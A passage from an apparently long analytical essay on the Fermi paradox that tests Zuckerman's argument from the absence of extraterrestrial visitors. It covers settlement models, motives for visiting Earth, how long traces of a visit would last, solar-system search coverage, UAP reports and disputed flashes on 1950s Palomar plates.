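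The researchers conclude that the absence of settlers on Earth does not prove that the Galaxy is empty. They are right if a million years is the relevant period.

### From a million years to two billion

They chose a million years because their simulations could not run for much longer, and they expect the probabilities to fall over longer periods. They do not work out how far. The following extrapolation is an inference from their figures, and does not appear in their paper. It assumes that the chance of settlers arriving is the same in every million years and does not depend on what happened before. Two billion years contains 2,000 such periods, so

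probability of none in 2 billion years = (probability of none in a million years)^2,000.

| Period without settlers | If the chance per million years is 0.1 | If it is 0.89 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 million years | 0.1 | 0.89 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 10 billion | 0.31 |
| 100 million years | 10^-100 | 1 in 115,000 |
| 2 billion years | 10^-2,000 | 10^-101 |

The chance that nobody comes in any given million years must be at least 99.85 per cent for there to be even a 5 per cent chance that nobody came in 2 billion years. Both examples are well below this, so they can explain the absence of settlers only if one of the assumptions is wrong.

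Settlers may have reached Earth and left traces that have since vanished. In the 89 per cent case, they would arrive about once every nine million years. If a settlement became unrecognisable after six million years, there would be an even chance of finding no sign of one today. In the other case, traces would have to vanish in about 300,000 years for the same chance. Under this explanation, Earth would have been settled hundreds or thousands of times.

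Another possibility is that Earth has stayed in an empty region for far longer than a million years, so that the million-year periods are not independent. The motion of the stars makes this difficult. The simulation in which settlements lasted 125,000 years covered a volume equal to a cube about 460 light-years on a side, so its empty regions were no wider than a few hundred light-years. The Sun moves at 30 kilometres a second relative to a typical neighbouring star, or about 100 light-years in a million years, and would leave a region of that size within a few million years. If Earth's surroundings changed completely only every ten million years, and Earth had an 89 per cent chance of being left alone throughout its time in each new region, the probability of its being left alone for 2 billion years would be 0.89^200, or about 1 in 13 billion. Each region would have to last 100 million years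 to raise that probability to 10 per cent.

The expansion may also have begun recently. If settlers had been spreading through this part of the Galaxy for only the past six million years, Earth would have an even chance of not having been reached in the 89 per cent case. But this relies on the coincidence that Hart objected to, because six million years is less than a thousandth of the Galaxy's age.

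Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues also raise the possibility that settlers passed Earth by because it did not suit them or because it already had life. Either would exclude the solar system from the fraction f. A planet's biology might well keep out living settlers, but self-replicating probes need only energy and raw materials, which almost any planetary system has. For them, f should be close to 1, and with a range of 10 light-years they would have nine or ten systems within reach from the start. They would occupy nearly all of those systems, including ones with no habitable planet, unless they usually broke down before copying themselves.

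## Why a civilisation would or would not come to Earth

A civilisation around a nearby star might have telescopes that could detect life on Earth and a ship that could get here, but it would still need a reason to come. Zuckerman thinks curiosity about other life would be reason enough for "most if not all" technological civilisations. How strongly that curiosity would draw them to Earth depends partly on how many other planets would satisfy it just as well.

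### Whether Earth stands out

Zuckerman estimates that the 200,000 single, old, Sun-like stars within 200 parsecs (650 light-years) have 60,000 potentially habitable planets. Of these, 6,000 would have life, and 600 of those would also have large areas of both land and sea.

Results from the Kepler telescope support the figure of 60,000, but the 6,000 and the 600 each depend on an assumed fraction of 10 per cent. Zuckerman accepts that his figure for life could be too low by a factor of a few or too high by orders of magnitude. All life on Earth uses molecules of the same handedness, which suggests to him that life may have begun here only once and may rarely begin at all. Life may also rarely last, since even if it began on Venus and Mars too, only Earth became a living world. The fraction with land and sea is just as uncertain, because planetary scientists don't know whether Earth's water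 came from asteroids and comets or from reactions between its early atmosphere and molten rock.

Zuckerman leaves out planets without both land and sea because he is choosing targets for radio signals and thinks technology can't develop on them. A civilisation interested in biology would keep all 6,000, but a ship travelling at 0.01c couldn't reach most of them. Within 100 light-years of a typical star, the same fractions give about 22 living worlds, two of which have land and sea. Earth would then be one of a couple of dozen planets worth studying, and one of two or three where somebody might one day answer a signal.

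Wandel doubts that life alone would attract anyone. If living worlds are common, a civilisation will probably have many that are closer than Earth. He compares visiting them all to sending a mission like Rosetta, which orbited a comet, to every asteroid in the asteroid belt. He assumes that a civilisation would send a probe only to a planet with signs of technology, which in Earth's case means radio. The first broadcasts that could escape through the upper atmosphere date from the 1930s, and a probe sent in response would need time to get here. For a probe travelling at speed v, the greatest distance from which it could have arrived by now is

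100 ÷ (1 + c/v) light-years.

A probe sent in response to Earth's first broadcasts could have arrived by now from up to 17 light-years away at 0.2c, or 9 at 0.1c. A probe slower than about 0.04c could not have arrived even from the nearest star. If the Galaxy has 10,000 civilisations and their probes travel at 0.1c, the probability that one of them is close enough is about 1 in 12,000. By Wandel's formula, a visit at that speed becomes likely about 11,000 years after a planet's first broadcasts, or 100,000 years if probes travel at 0.01c. If every civilisation followed his rule, none would have sent a probe to Earth before its first broadcasts, however many civilisations there were. The visit argument would then fail, because the absence of visitors during the two billion years before those broadcasts would be no evidence that civilisations are rare.

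Whether a civilisation has to be so selective depends on how many living worlds it can reach. Wandel's count can include red dwarfs and binary stars, and he assumes that a tenth of all stars have a living planet. At the stellar density he quotes, there would be about 1,700 living worlds within 100 light-years, compared with 22 using Zuckerman's figures. The table shows the cost of sending one ship to each world, using Singer's estimate of roughly 10 trillion dollars per ship.

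| | Old, single, Sun-like stars | All stars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Living worlds within 100 light-years | 22 | 1,700 |
| Cost per year to visit them all in 100,000 years | $2.2 billion | $170 billion |
| Living worlds that come into range in a billion years | 30,000 | 2 million |
| Cost per year to visit them all in a billion years | $300 million | $20 billion |

A civilisation that lasted a billion years could visit every living world that came into range, even in the more crowded case, for less than NASA's budget of about $25 billion a year. Wandel's rule makes more sense for a civilisation that lasts 100,000 years and has 1,700 planets to choose from.

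His rule would also work badly for a civilisation that hoped to meet other technological beings. A probe that left a star 100 light-years away as soon as Earth's first broadcasts could be detected there would reach Earth about 10,100 years after they were sent. If civilisations tend to be short-lived, that could easily be too late, and it would be better to station a probe at each world with life beforehand.

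### Common life and rare civilisations

Wandel's objection seems to leave the visit argument with a problem whether life is common or rare. If life is common, civilisations could be numerous and have no particular reason to come to Earth. If life is rare, Zuckerman expects civilisations to be rarer still. His conclusion would then be correct, but the absence of visitors would not have established it.

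A planet can be unusual within 100 light-years without being unusual in the Galaxy, but the dilemma assumes that life is either common everywhere or rare everywhere. The table starts from Zuckerman's 20 billion old, single, Sun-like stars and varies the share of potentially habitable planets that have life. The last column gives the share of planets with life that would need to have a civilisation for the Galaxy to contain 10,000 civilisations.

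| Habitable planets with life | Living worlds within 100 light-years | Living worlds in the Galaxy | Share needing a civilisation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 220 | 6 billion | 1 in 600,000 |
| 10% | 22 | 600 million | 1 in 60,000 |
| 1% | 2 | 60 million | 1 in 6,000 |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 6 million | 1 in 600 |
| 0.001% | 0.002 | 60,000 | 1 in 6 |

If between 0.1 and 1 per cent of habitable planets have life, a civilisation near the Sun would find Earth and perhaps one or two other living worlds within range, so Earth would be a remarkable discovery. The Galaxy would still have millions of living worlds, enough for many civilisations. The argument that a civilisation would have visited Earth is therefore strongest in this range. It is weaker if all habitable planets have life, because hundreds of other living worlds would be within range. If only 0.001 per cent have life, there would probably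 be few civilisations, whether or not any had visited Earth.

If the Habitable Worlds Observatory examined 25 suitable planets and found no life on any of them, astronomers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that life exists on fewer than about 11 per cent of such planets.

### Whether telescopes make the trip unnecessary

Zuckerman's paper on 'Oumuamua contains a good argument for staying at home. Zuckerman compares two ways of looking at Earth. One is a 10-metre telescope, the largest that 'Oumuamua could reasonably have carried, at the distance of the Sun from Earth. The other is an array of telescopes 5 parsecs (16 light-years) away, spread over a distance equal to that between Earth and the Moon. The smallest detail that each can make out is roughly the wavelength times the distance, divided by the width of the instrument. In green light, this gives

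array: (5 × 10^-7 m) × (1.5 × 10^17 m) ÷ (3.8 × 10^8 m) ≈ 200 m

telescope: (5 × 10^-7 m) × (1.5 × 10^11 m) ÷ (10 m) ≈ 7,500 m.

From another star, the array resolves detail 37 times finer than the spacecraft does. From 100 light-years away, it could still distinguish features 1.2 kilometres across, a sixth the size of the smallest the spacecraft could.

This comparison covers sharpness but not brightness. At 16 light-years, each square metre of mirror receives fewer than 4,000 photons of green and yellow light a day from the whole of Earth, and the array divides them among three billion patches. Even with the mirror area of a single telescope 550 metres wide, the array would need about a year to collect 100 photons from each patch. It could map coastlines by correcting for Earth's rotation and combining many days of observations, but clouds and migrating herds would be too blurred to see.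 The spacecraft's telescope would receive more than a million photons a second from each of its coarser patches, so it could photograph storms as they developed.

Space telescopes could not identify the molecules inside a cell. Zuckerman asks how anyone could know without travelling whether all life consists of proteins and nucleic acids, depends on carbon, or uses liquid water as its solvent. Telescopes could help with the question about water by detecting water vapour and the glint of starlight on an ocean. They could also detect the "red edge", the sharp rise in the light that plants reflect just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. But organisms with very different chemistry might produce the same gases, and a planet's spectrum would not show what their genes were made of.

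So he is right that a civilisation would have to go and take samples. But a probe high above the atmosphere, where he expects to find one, couldn't take them either without landing or sending down a smaller craft. Curiosity about biochemistry is therefore a reason to visit Earth's surface, but only a weak reason to stay in orbit.

Each visit would probably teach a civilisation less than the one before. Suppose every living world it has studied, including its own, has the same biochemistry. A rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, for cases where nothing else is known, gives the chance that the next will differ as 1 in m + 2, where m is the number already studied. That is 1 in 4 after two worlds, 1 in 24 after 22, and 1 in 102 after 100. A civilisation with only a few living worlds in range would have good reason to visit all of them, but one that had already sampled a hundred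 would need another reason, such as an interest in the organisms' history or behaviour.

The long wait for results is a bigger problem. Zuckerman thinks that nobody would have launched 'Oumuamua, because its results would not have been known for about 100,000 years. He adds that people have always discounted the future, and that there is no reason to expect another species' motives to be very different. The same reasoning counts against a voyage of 10,000 years. If a civilisation values a discovery 0.1 per cent less for every year it has to wait, a discovery 10,000 years away is worth 1/22,000 as much as one today. At 0.01 per cent a year, it is still worth more than a third as much. Zuckerman's travellers must therefore be far more patient than people usually are.

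Some people are that patient, at least when the effort required is small. The group planning the 80,000-year Fermi Explorer flight will not live to see it pass Alpha Centauri. But building a small probe with existing thrusters takes much less work than a project that would occupy a million people for a century.

### Escape from a dying star

A civilisation might build starships to survive. Stars like the Sun grow hotter with age and then swell into red giants, so a civilisation that lasts long enough must move or adapt. *Infrared and Optical Detectability of Dyson Spheres at White Dwarf Stars* (2022) cites Zuckerman's 1985 paper on this kind of escape and distinguishes this motive from curiosity about biology, because the two lead to different destinations.

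Hansen and Zuckerman proposed that a civilisation move when another star passes close by, because covering half the distance in the same time requires half the speed and a quarter of the energy. Suitable passages occur every few tens of millions of years, and each remains favourable for a few thousand years. Hansen looked for pairs of stars that come within about 0.16 light-years of each other, or 10,000 times the Earth–Sun distance. A ship travelling at 0.01c would cross that gap in 16 years.

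Migrating civilisations would rarely head for the Sun. Of the 2 million old, single, Sun-like stars that have come within 100 light-years of the Sun in the past two billion years, only about five should have come within 0.16 light-years. If the Galaxy has 10,000 civilisations, the chance that any of those five stars had one is about 1 in 400,000. The Sun would also be a poor choice of refuge. *Galactic settlement of low-mass stars as a resolution to the Fermi paradox* (2022) supposes that migrants would look for smaller stars, which shine steadily for 30 billion to more than 100 billion years. The Sun will shine steadily for about 10 billion years in total, and nearly half of that time has passed.

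Gertz (2020), in *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)*, thinks that migration to another star is practically impossible. The travellers would have to keep a sealed ecosystem in balance, recycle almost everything, and preserve their skills and sense of purpose for hundreds of generations. On arrival they might have to wait many thousands of years while they made a planet habitable. Most of the population would have to stay behind, so the civilisation would still need a way to survive at home. It could move outwards as its star swelled, since the region warm enough for liquid water would shift to between 7 and 15 times Earth's distance from the Sun.

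Many of these difficulties would be much less serious on a crossing of 16 years, because they come from the length of the voyage. Gertz's argument also covers only living beings, so it gives no reason to doubt that a civilisation would send an uncrewed probe. He makes a better case against settling on Earth. Local microbes might infect the settlers, or local life might leave no room for their crops, and changing the air to suit them would probably poison the existing inhabitants. Earth's life could therefore deter settlers, although it could also attract scientists.

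### Restraint, fear and boredom

*The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox* (Haqq-Misra and Baum, 2009) suggests that civilisations do not fill the Galaxy because they can't keep growing. Human societies that expand exponentially tend to exhaust their resources, and some have collapsed. Others, such as the !Kung San of the Kalahari Desert, have lived within the limits of their resources. If the same is true elsewhere, fast-growing civilisations collapse and the long-lived ones spread slowly or not at all.

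This objection applies to the expansion argument, which requires settlement to continue from star to star. It hardly affects the visit argument, because a civilisation could send a ship every few thousand years without growing. Haqq-Misra and Baum suggest that slow-growing civilisations might explore with small, long-lived probes, and they recommend searching the solar system for such probes.

A civilisation might restrict exploration by self-replicating probes because it fears losing control of them. In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) describes a warning by Carl Sagan and William Newman that such probes could spread through the Galaxy like an infection, and that advanced civilisations might refuse to build them. Ivliev replies that a careful civilisation could limit the number of copies and keep the power to shut each probe down. Remote shutdown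 would be hard to rely on when an order takes a century to arrive and a copying error might have disabled the switch.

But a civilisation that wanted to study Earth wouldn't need probes that copy themselves. Ivliev considers a 10-kilogram probe, which at 0.01c has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10^13 joules, or 12.5 million kilowatt-hours. That much electricity would cost $1.25 million at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A civilisation that launched one probe a year would take 10,000 years to send one to each of 10,000 stars within 100 light-years. Braking would add to the cost, and a 10-kilogram craft might be too small to do much biology, but this kind of exploration carries no risk of infection.

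In Corbet's model, civilisations stop exploring out of both boredom and fear. They reach similar limits in their technology, so each new one they meet has less to teach them. Eventually the interest of another meeting no longer outweighs the danger that their self-replicating probes will turn on them. As an illustration, Corbet supposes that the Galaxy has 100,000 civilisations and that each stops after meeting 100 others. A civilisation whose probes spread at 0.001c would meet that many in less than two million years, after exploring 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

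With those figures, boredom sets in too late to explain why nobody has come to Earth. If 100,000 civilisations each explored 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, a typical star would be in the territory of about 100 of them. Even if civilisations reached by another's probes never sent out their own, 1,000 exploring civilisations would be enough to cover the Galaxy roughly once. Corbet's explanation works better if civilisations detect one another's radio signals and lose interest before they build any probes. He acknowledges that his weakest assumption may be that there are enough civilisations to stop exploration, or that none of them want to send self-replicating probes.

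Machines might not share these fears, or might not get bored. Zuckerman considers artificial intelligence that serves a biological species, works with it as an equal, or has taken over completely. He thinks that even after a takeover, the machines could still be interested in contact if their makers had managed to give them consciousness and emotions, including curiosity.

Ivliev expects that once machines can run industry in space with little help, probes will become so cheap and useful that at least some civilisations would send them. The probes could make scientific observations, preserve life and knowledge, and provide insurance against disaster at home. These purposes don't depend on emotion, so Ivliev rejects Sergey Popov's suggestion that rational machines would see no point in expansion because the usual reasons for it are prestige and romance. Of the purposes Ivliev lists, only scientific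 observation is a reason to choose Earth in particular. A backup copy of a civilisation's knowledge would be just as safe near a star with no living planet.

### Whether one motive can apply to everyone

Hart rejected all explanations based on what extraterrestrials prefer. The inhabitants of a planet of Vega might have had no interest in space travel in 600,000 BC, he wrote, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently. Even if they never became interested, that would not explain why nobody came from Procyon, Sirius or Altair. Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, use the term "monocultural fallacy" for the mistake of applying a motive that might fit one culture of one species to every culture of every species throughout the Galaxy's history.

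The same applies to factions within a species. As Wright and colleagues point out, Europeans in general had little wish to cross the Atlantic before the fifteenth century, but a few crossed it anyway. They use the same reasoning against limits to growth. A civilisation might keep its population constant forever and still contain a group that launches a ship every 10,000 years, for whatever reason.

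Small chances add up over such periods. A typical passing star stays within 100 light-years of the Sun for about 830,000 years. If there is a 1 per cent chance in each 10,000 years that some group on one of its planets sends a ship to Earth, the chance of at least one ship being sent is 1 − 0.99^83, or 57 per cent. If the chance in each period is 0.1 per cent, the total is 8 per cent. These figures assume that the periods are independent, which would not be true if a stable government or an inherited lack of curiosity lasted the whole time.

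Such a government is easier to imagine in a single planetary system than across many. Wright and colleagues argue that cultures separated by light-years must diverge, because nobody can coordinate people who take decades to answer a message. Within one system, messages take hours, so an authority could watch every launch site and forbid interstellar flights for as long as it held power. Zuckerman's civilisations may occupy only one system, so Wright and colleagues' argument about distance doesn't apply to them, although Hart's argument about time still does.

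An explanation for non-arrival that allows many exceptions is useless against Hart's argument but can greatly weaken Zuckerman's. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *The Search for Technosignatures* that a single exploring civilisation would be enough to spread across the Galaxy. Similarly, *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) argues that self-destruction would do little to explain why we see no civilisations if it stopped only 99 per cent of them. Zuckerman's argument, however, depends on the proportion of civilisations that would come. If 99 per cent stayed at home, the 95 per cent limit on the number of civilisations would rise from 30,000 to 3 million.

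Wandel's rule would remove the visit argument altogether only if it held without exception. That would mean that no civilisation in range, over two billion years, had a group that cared about life for its own sake, which is hard to believe. If 10 per cent of civilisations ignored the rule and sent ships to living worlds, the limit would be 300,000.

Zuckerman risks the opposite mistake by inferring from human nature and history that technological beings would explore. Humans are a single example, and they have not yet sent a probe to another star's planets. The argument that civilisations are too varied to all stay at home also implies that they would not all come to Earth. Zuckerman's limit of 10,000 depends on the assumption that every civilisation he counts would have sent something, which he can make only because he counts just those interested in contact.

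Any civilisation that can recognise a living world at 100 light-years must have spent generations doing astronomy, and it probably built the telescope because it wanted to know whether other life exists. Civilisations with no curiosity would rarely get that far, so those that do are probably more curious than average. This is a better reason to expect curiosity than the human example alone. But a telescope gives its builders answers within their lifetimes, while a ship travelling at 0.01c would provide no answers until it arrived 10,000 years later.

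## What we know about past visits

The visit argument assumes that visitors would have left something we would notice, and that we have noticed nothing. "Nobody is here" can mean four things, and the evidence is much stronger for some of them than for others.

The best-supported claim is that nobody has taken over Earth. Crawford argues that if anyone had, we would not be here with our own evolutionary history intact. Fossils show animals evolving without a break for more than 500 million years, and every organism biologists have studied uses the same basic genetic chemistry. This evidence rules out settlers who replaced Earth's life or stayed for good, but not a colony that lasted 1,000 years and died out.

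We can be fairly confident that no extraterrestrials live openly on Earth now, because people have spread over most of the land. We can be much less sure that the solar system contains no working probe, because we can rule one out only in places that someone has examined closely enough. We can be least sure that nobody ever came, because even a thorough search would miss a visit whose traces have not lasted.

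Hart's argument depends only on the two stronger claims. Zuckerman's works only if a probe stayed and remained recognisable, or if a visit left some other lasting trace.

### An incomplete search

Freitas (1985), in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, disputes both the logic of and the evidence for the argument that extraterrestrials do not exist because we have not observed them. The argument's premises are that if extraterrestrials exist, they are probably here, and that if they are here, we have probably observed them. Freitas points out that the conclusion does not follow, because something can be probable and still not happen. He adds that nobody has the statistics to estimate these probabilities.

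If no probe has reached Earth, that doesn't prove that extraterrestrials do not exist, but it could still make their existence less likely. Suppose we start with even odds that civilisations are common. Suppose also that, if they are, there is a 90 per cent chance that one has sent a probe here, and a 90 per cent chance that we would have noticed it. Having noticed nothing, we should lower the probability that civilisations are common from 50 per cent to 16 per cent. But if the chance of noticing a probe is only 1 per cent, the probability falls only to 49.8 per cent.

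How much we have searched therefore matters more than the logic. Freitas concluded that telescopes could not have detected a probe 1 to 10 metres across if it was farther away than a limit of 0.01 to 1 times the Earth–Sun distance. That left at least 99.999 per cent of the space around the Sun unexplored. He estimated that 99.96 per cent of the solar system's surface area had not been examined in enough detail to find such a probe.

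His figure for surface area is misleading, because more than 90 per cent of his total must be the cloud tops of the giant planets, where no probe could rest. About 97 per cent of the solid surface was unexamined in 1985. Satellites have since photographed nearly all of Earth's land and most of the Moon at a resolution of about a metre, but those two areas together make up only about 11 per cent of the solid surface.

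Gray argues that there is no paradox. Hart's reasoning is a *reductio ad absurdum*, which assumes that extraterrestrials exist and derives a conclusion that looks false. It works only if all its other assumptions are true, and nobody knows whether they are. Gray observes that people two hundred years ago could have said of dinosaurs that "they are not here", and much evidence has been found since. The comparison is a good one for a brief visit long ago, whose remains might be buried, but it is less apt for a permanent takeover, which would be evident without digging.

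Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, turned Freitas's complaint into a calculation. They too considered probes of 1 to 10 metres, and left out any that their makers had camouflaged. If s is the share of a region that people have searched at fine enough resolution without finding anything, and the odds against a probe being there were Θ to 1 before the search, then

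probability of no probe = Θ ÷ (Θ + 1 − s).

Photographs too coarse to show the probe do not count as a search. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu started from even odds (Θ = 1). The last column of the table applies their formula to starting odds of 99 to 1 against a probe.

| Region | Share searched | Probability of no probe, from even odds | From 99 to 1 against |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth | 70% to 100% | 77% to 100% | 99.7% to 100% |
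| Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% | at most 99.5% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% | at most 99.1% |
| Asteroid belt and beyond | at most 0.1% | 50% | 99% |

Outside Earth and the Moon, the answer depends almost entirely on a person's starting opinion. Even odds are also a generous assumption in favour of probes. If each of ten regions had an even chance of containing one, the chance that all ten were empty would be less than 1 in 1,000, so the assumption makes a solar system without probes very unlikely before any search. The useful result is the second column, which shows how little of the solar system anyone has searched.

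### What the photographs cover

The Moon is the best-mapped body after Earth. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed it at resolutions as fine as half a metre, sharp enough to show the equipment and tracks left by the Apollo astronauts. A 10-metre probe would be about 20 pixels wide in such images, and a 1-metre probe only two. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu concede that even the larger probe might be mistaken for a boulder, and they suggest looking for objects with an unusual temperature or composition.

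There are too many images for people to check by eye. Vidal and colleagues report that machine-learning programs have found the Apollo 15 landing site in preliminary studies, but that nobody has yet searched all the images systematically. Centauri Dreams' *Interstellar probes moving beyond Bracewell* (2026) describes AI models that have found debris from several human missions. These programs work best on objects that resemble human spacecraft. Haqq-Misra's *Framing the Possibility Space for Technosignature Searches* (2026) warns that extraterrestrial technology might be detectable with our instruments but unrecognisable.

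People also see artificial shapes where there are none. Some researchers have suggested exploring angular ridges on the floor of Paracelsus C, a crater on the far side of the Moon, for signs of technology. Impacts, cooling melt and contraction of the ground can all produce such ridges, and Vidal and colleagues treat a natural origin as the main explanation.

Maps of other worlds are far coarser. According to Vidal and colleagues, the best global maps show details of about 250 metres on Mercury and a kilometre on Venus, and spacecraft have photographed only about 1 per cent of Mars at a resolution of a metre. A probe could sit in the open on any of these planets without appearing on a map.

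### How long a trace would last on Earth and the Moon

Erosion and the movement of the crust destroy most surfaces on Earth within a few million years. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt and the astrophysicist Adam Frank asked whether we could tell if an industrial civilisation had existed here long before humans. According to Vidal and colleagues, they concluded that artefacts or fossils more than four million years old would be unlikely to turn up. Zuckerman's argument covers two billion years. If visitors came once, at a random time in that period, the chance that they came recently enough to leave objects we could find on Earth is 1 in 500. In some versions of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues' model, settlers could also have lived here and left nothing that we would find.

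Chemical traces can last much longer than objects. Schmidt and Frank suggest looking for plutonium-244 and curium-247, which have half-lives of millions of years. In 1972, scientists found that uranium from a mine at Oklo in Gabon contained too little uranium-235, as spent reactor fuel does. A natural chain reaction had taken place there almost two billion years ago. Nuclear waste in stable rock could therefore remain recognisable for as long as Zuckerman's argument requires, but we would find it only if visitors had left some and geologists happened to dig there.

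A visit would leave much less behind than an industrial civilisation would. Schmidt and Frank estimate that all the pollution humanity has produced would form a layer of sediment about a centimetre thick. A crew that camped in one valley for a century would leave no global layer, and its camp could be unrecognisable in far less than four million years.

The Moon preserves things better because it has no weather, but small impacts constantly churn its soil. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, give the depth of this mixing after t years as

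depth = 0.0000345 metres × t^0.47.

This works out at about 2 centimetres after a million years, 20 centimetres after 100 million and 80 centimetres after two billion. Footprints would disappear within a few million years. A metre-sized object would not sink far, but larger impacts would eventually break it up. Metre-sized boulders on the Moon typically last tens of millions of years, and a hollow spacecraft would probably not last longer. After that, only fragments too small to see from orbit would remain.

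### Whether a probe could stay in high orbit

Zuckerman does not calculate how long a probe could stay in the high orbit where he expects to find one. Freitas (1983), in *If They Are Here, Where Are They?*, reviewed which orbits would last. Air drag will bring down a satellite that comes within 5,500 kilometres of Earth's surface in less than a million years, but would take about the age of the solar system to bring down one that never comes closer than 8,000 kilometres. Pressure from sunlight would take at least a billion years to remove anything larger than about 20 centimetres.

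The Moon limits how far from Earth an orbit can be stable. Freitas gives 244,000 kilometres from Earth's centre as the largest stable circular orbit in the plane of the Moon's orbit. The limit was lower two billion years ago, when the Moon was perhaps 10 to 15 per cent closer. Steeply tilted orbits are much less stable, because the Moon and Sun gradually stretch them until their lowest point reaches the atmosphere, sometimes within decades or centuries.

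A dead probe could therefore probably stay in any of a wide range of orbits for a billion years, as long as it circled close to the plane of the Moon's orbit. These limits come from simplified calculations that do not follow an orbit through a billion years of changes in the pull of the Moon and Sun. A working probe could correct small drifts with its engines.

A probe in a stable orbit would also have to survive meteoroids. Freitas's formula for survival time appears to mix grams with kilograms. As written, it implies that meteoroids would shatter a solid block one metre wide in about 200,000 years and a ten-metre block in about 650,000, which would rule out Zuckerman's probe. With the units corrected, the survival times are 200 million and 650 million years. The uncorrected times are too short because the largest particle likely to hit the ten-metre block in 650,000 years would weigh a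 few tens of grams and strike with the energy of one or two kilograms of TNT, far too little to shatter 2,500 tonnes of rock.

A spacecraft may not last even that long, because it has thin walls and delicate parts. As a rough check, many stony meteorites were metre-sized rocks that travelled through space for millions or tens of millions of years before they fell. A probe that could not repair itself would probably stop working, and might well break apart, long before a billion years had passed.

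| Where | What might remain | How long it might be recognisable | Share of two billion years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth's surface | objects and ruins | 4 million years | 0.2% |
| Moon's surface | a metre-sized probe | tens of millions of years | a few per cent |
| High Earth orbit | a dead metre-sized probe | tens to hundreds of millions of years | a few per cent to a third |
| Lunar soil | fragments of unusual material | up to 4 billion years | 100% |

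The fifth premise is therefore reasonable if a probe maintains itself indefinitely, but weak if the probe breaks down or if a crew visits and goes home. If every civilisation in range sent a ship but the traces lasted only four million years, the 95 per cent limit on the number of civilisations would rise from 30,000 to 15 million.

High Earth orbit is a good place to search. Freitas calculated that a telescope able to observe activity on Earth's surface from there would be 3 to 30 metres wide, so a probe carrying one should be fairly easy to see. Before the space age, the astronomer Clyde Tombaugh led a five-year search for small natural satellites that produced 15,567 photographs but left about 90 per cent of the high-orbit region unexamined. Asteroid surveys now detect much fainter objects. In 2020, one found 2020 CD3, a rock about a metre wide that Earth had temporarily captured. Astronomers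 would probably have noticed a 10-metre probe by now, unless they had mistaken it for one of the thousands of human-made objects in orbit.

Some probes might instead be near the two points 60 degrees ahead of and behind the Moon in its orbit, where the combined gravity of Earth and the Moon can hold an object. Freitas and Francisco Valdes photographed those regions and found nothing. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu think that sunlight would push a probe of 1 to 10 metres out of those regions unless the probe had an engine, but the calculations that Freitas cites imply that sunlight has little effect on anything wider than about 20 centimetres.

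### Unidentified aerial phenomena

Some people think visitors are here now and that witnesses have seen their craft. Investigators attribute about 90 to 95 per cent of reports of unidentified aerial phenomena, formerly called UFOs, to planets, balloons, aircraft, birds, camera faults or similar causes. The United States Air Force's Project Blue Book left 6 per cent of about 12,000 reports unexplained. Vidal and colleagues include the subject in their review because visiting craft are logically possible, not because they think existing data support the idea.

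A sighting may remain unexplained only because the report contains too little information. One analysis estimated that objects in a few well-known cases accelerated at hundreds or thousands of times Earth's gravity, but such estimates depend on knowing how far away the object was. Vidal and colleagues want calibrated instruments used to confirm these estimates. The Galileo Project, founded in 2021, combines cameras, radar, microphones and magnetic sensors so that researchers can check one instrument's readings against another's.

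Zuckerman points out that half the world's people now carry a camera phone, yet there is no convincing picture of an alien craft. In an ordinary phone photo, a 10-metre craft would be about 30 pixels wide at one kilometre but only a few pixels wide at 10 kilometres. His argument therefore counts strongly against frequent close encounters but only weakly against distant ones.

Crawford gives three reasons for rejecting extraterrestrial visitors as the explanation for unexplained sightings. Nothing connects such sightings with extraterrestrials in particular, there is no persuasive evidence that extraterrestrials are responsible, and visitors today would imply a Galaxy with many civilisations, for which there is no other sign. The last reason is the weakest, because a single civilisation with self-replicating probes could have sent one to every star. The other two are enough to defend the sixth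 premise.

### Flashes on old photographs

A more specific claim is that artificial objects may have orbited Earth before humans launched the first satellite in 1957. It is based on earlier photographs from the Palomar Observatory in California. Beatriz Villarroel, an astronomer at Nordita in Stockholm, and her colleagues found points of light that each appear on only one photographic plate. On 12 April 1950, nine appeared close together in a single exposure of about 50 minutes. An orbiting object would normally leave a streak in that time, but a brief glint of sunlight from a flat surface on the object would leave a dot.

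In 2025, Villarroel and her colleagues reported that the flashes were more common around the dates of nuclear weapons tests, and that fewer than expected appeared in Earth's shadow, where an object can't reflect sunlight. Doherty (2026), in *Independent Replication of Nuclear Test-Transient Correlations and Earth Shadow Deficit*, found both patterns again. For objects at the height of geostationary satellites, about 1.4 per cent of the flashes should have been in the shadow, but only 499, or 0.46 per cent, were. Doherty's analysis was independent, but it used flashes from the same photographs, so a bias in how the catalogue was compiled could have produced the patterns in both studies.

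Watters and colleagues argue that the link with nuclear tests comes entirely from the telescope's observing schedule. They also analysed a smaller sample of 4,866 flashes and found no shortage of them in the shadow. In *A Response to paper Critical Evaluation of Studies Alleging Evidence for Technosignatures* (2026), defenders of the claim reply that this sample is unsuitable because Watters and colleagues had to guess which plate each flash came from. They add that flaws in a plate can't follow the shadow as it moves across the sky. That is a fair point about random flaws, but the two sides also disagree about whether the shortage exists.

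Examining the plates has not settled what the dots are. Yang and Villarroel (2026), in *Microscopy assessment of two multiple-transient candidates*, report that all nine dots from 1950 are on the original glass plate, so the scanner did not create them. The dots are sharper and rounder than the stars, which fits either a very short flash or a flaw in the light-sensitive coating. They are in a corner of the plate, where such flaws are more common, and the person who inspected it thought flaws were a reasonable explanation. Yang and Villarroel accept that magnification can't distinguish a flash from a flaw.

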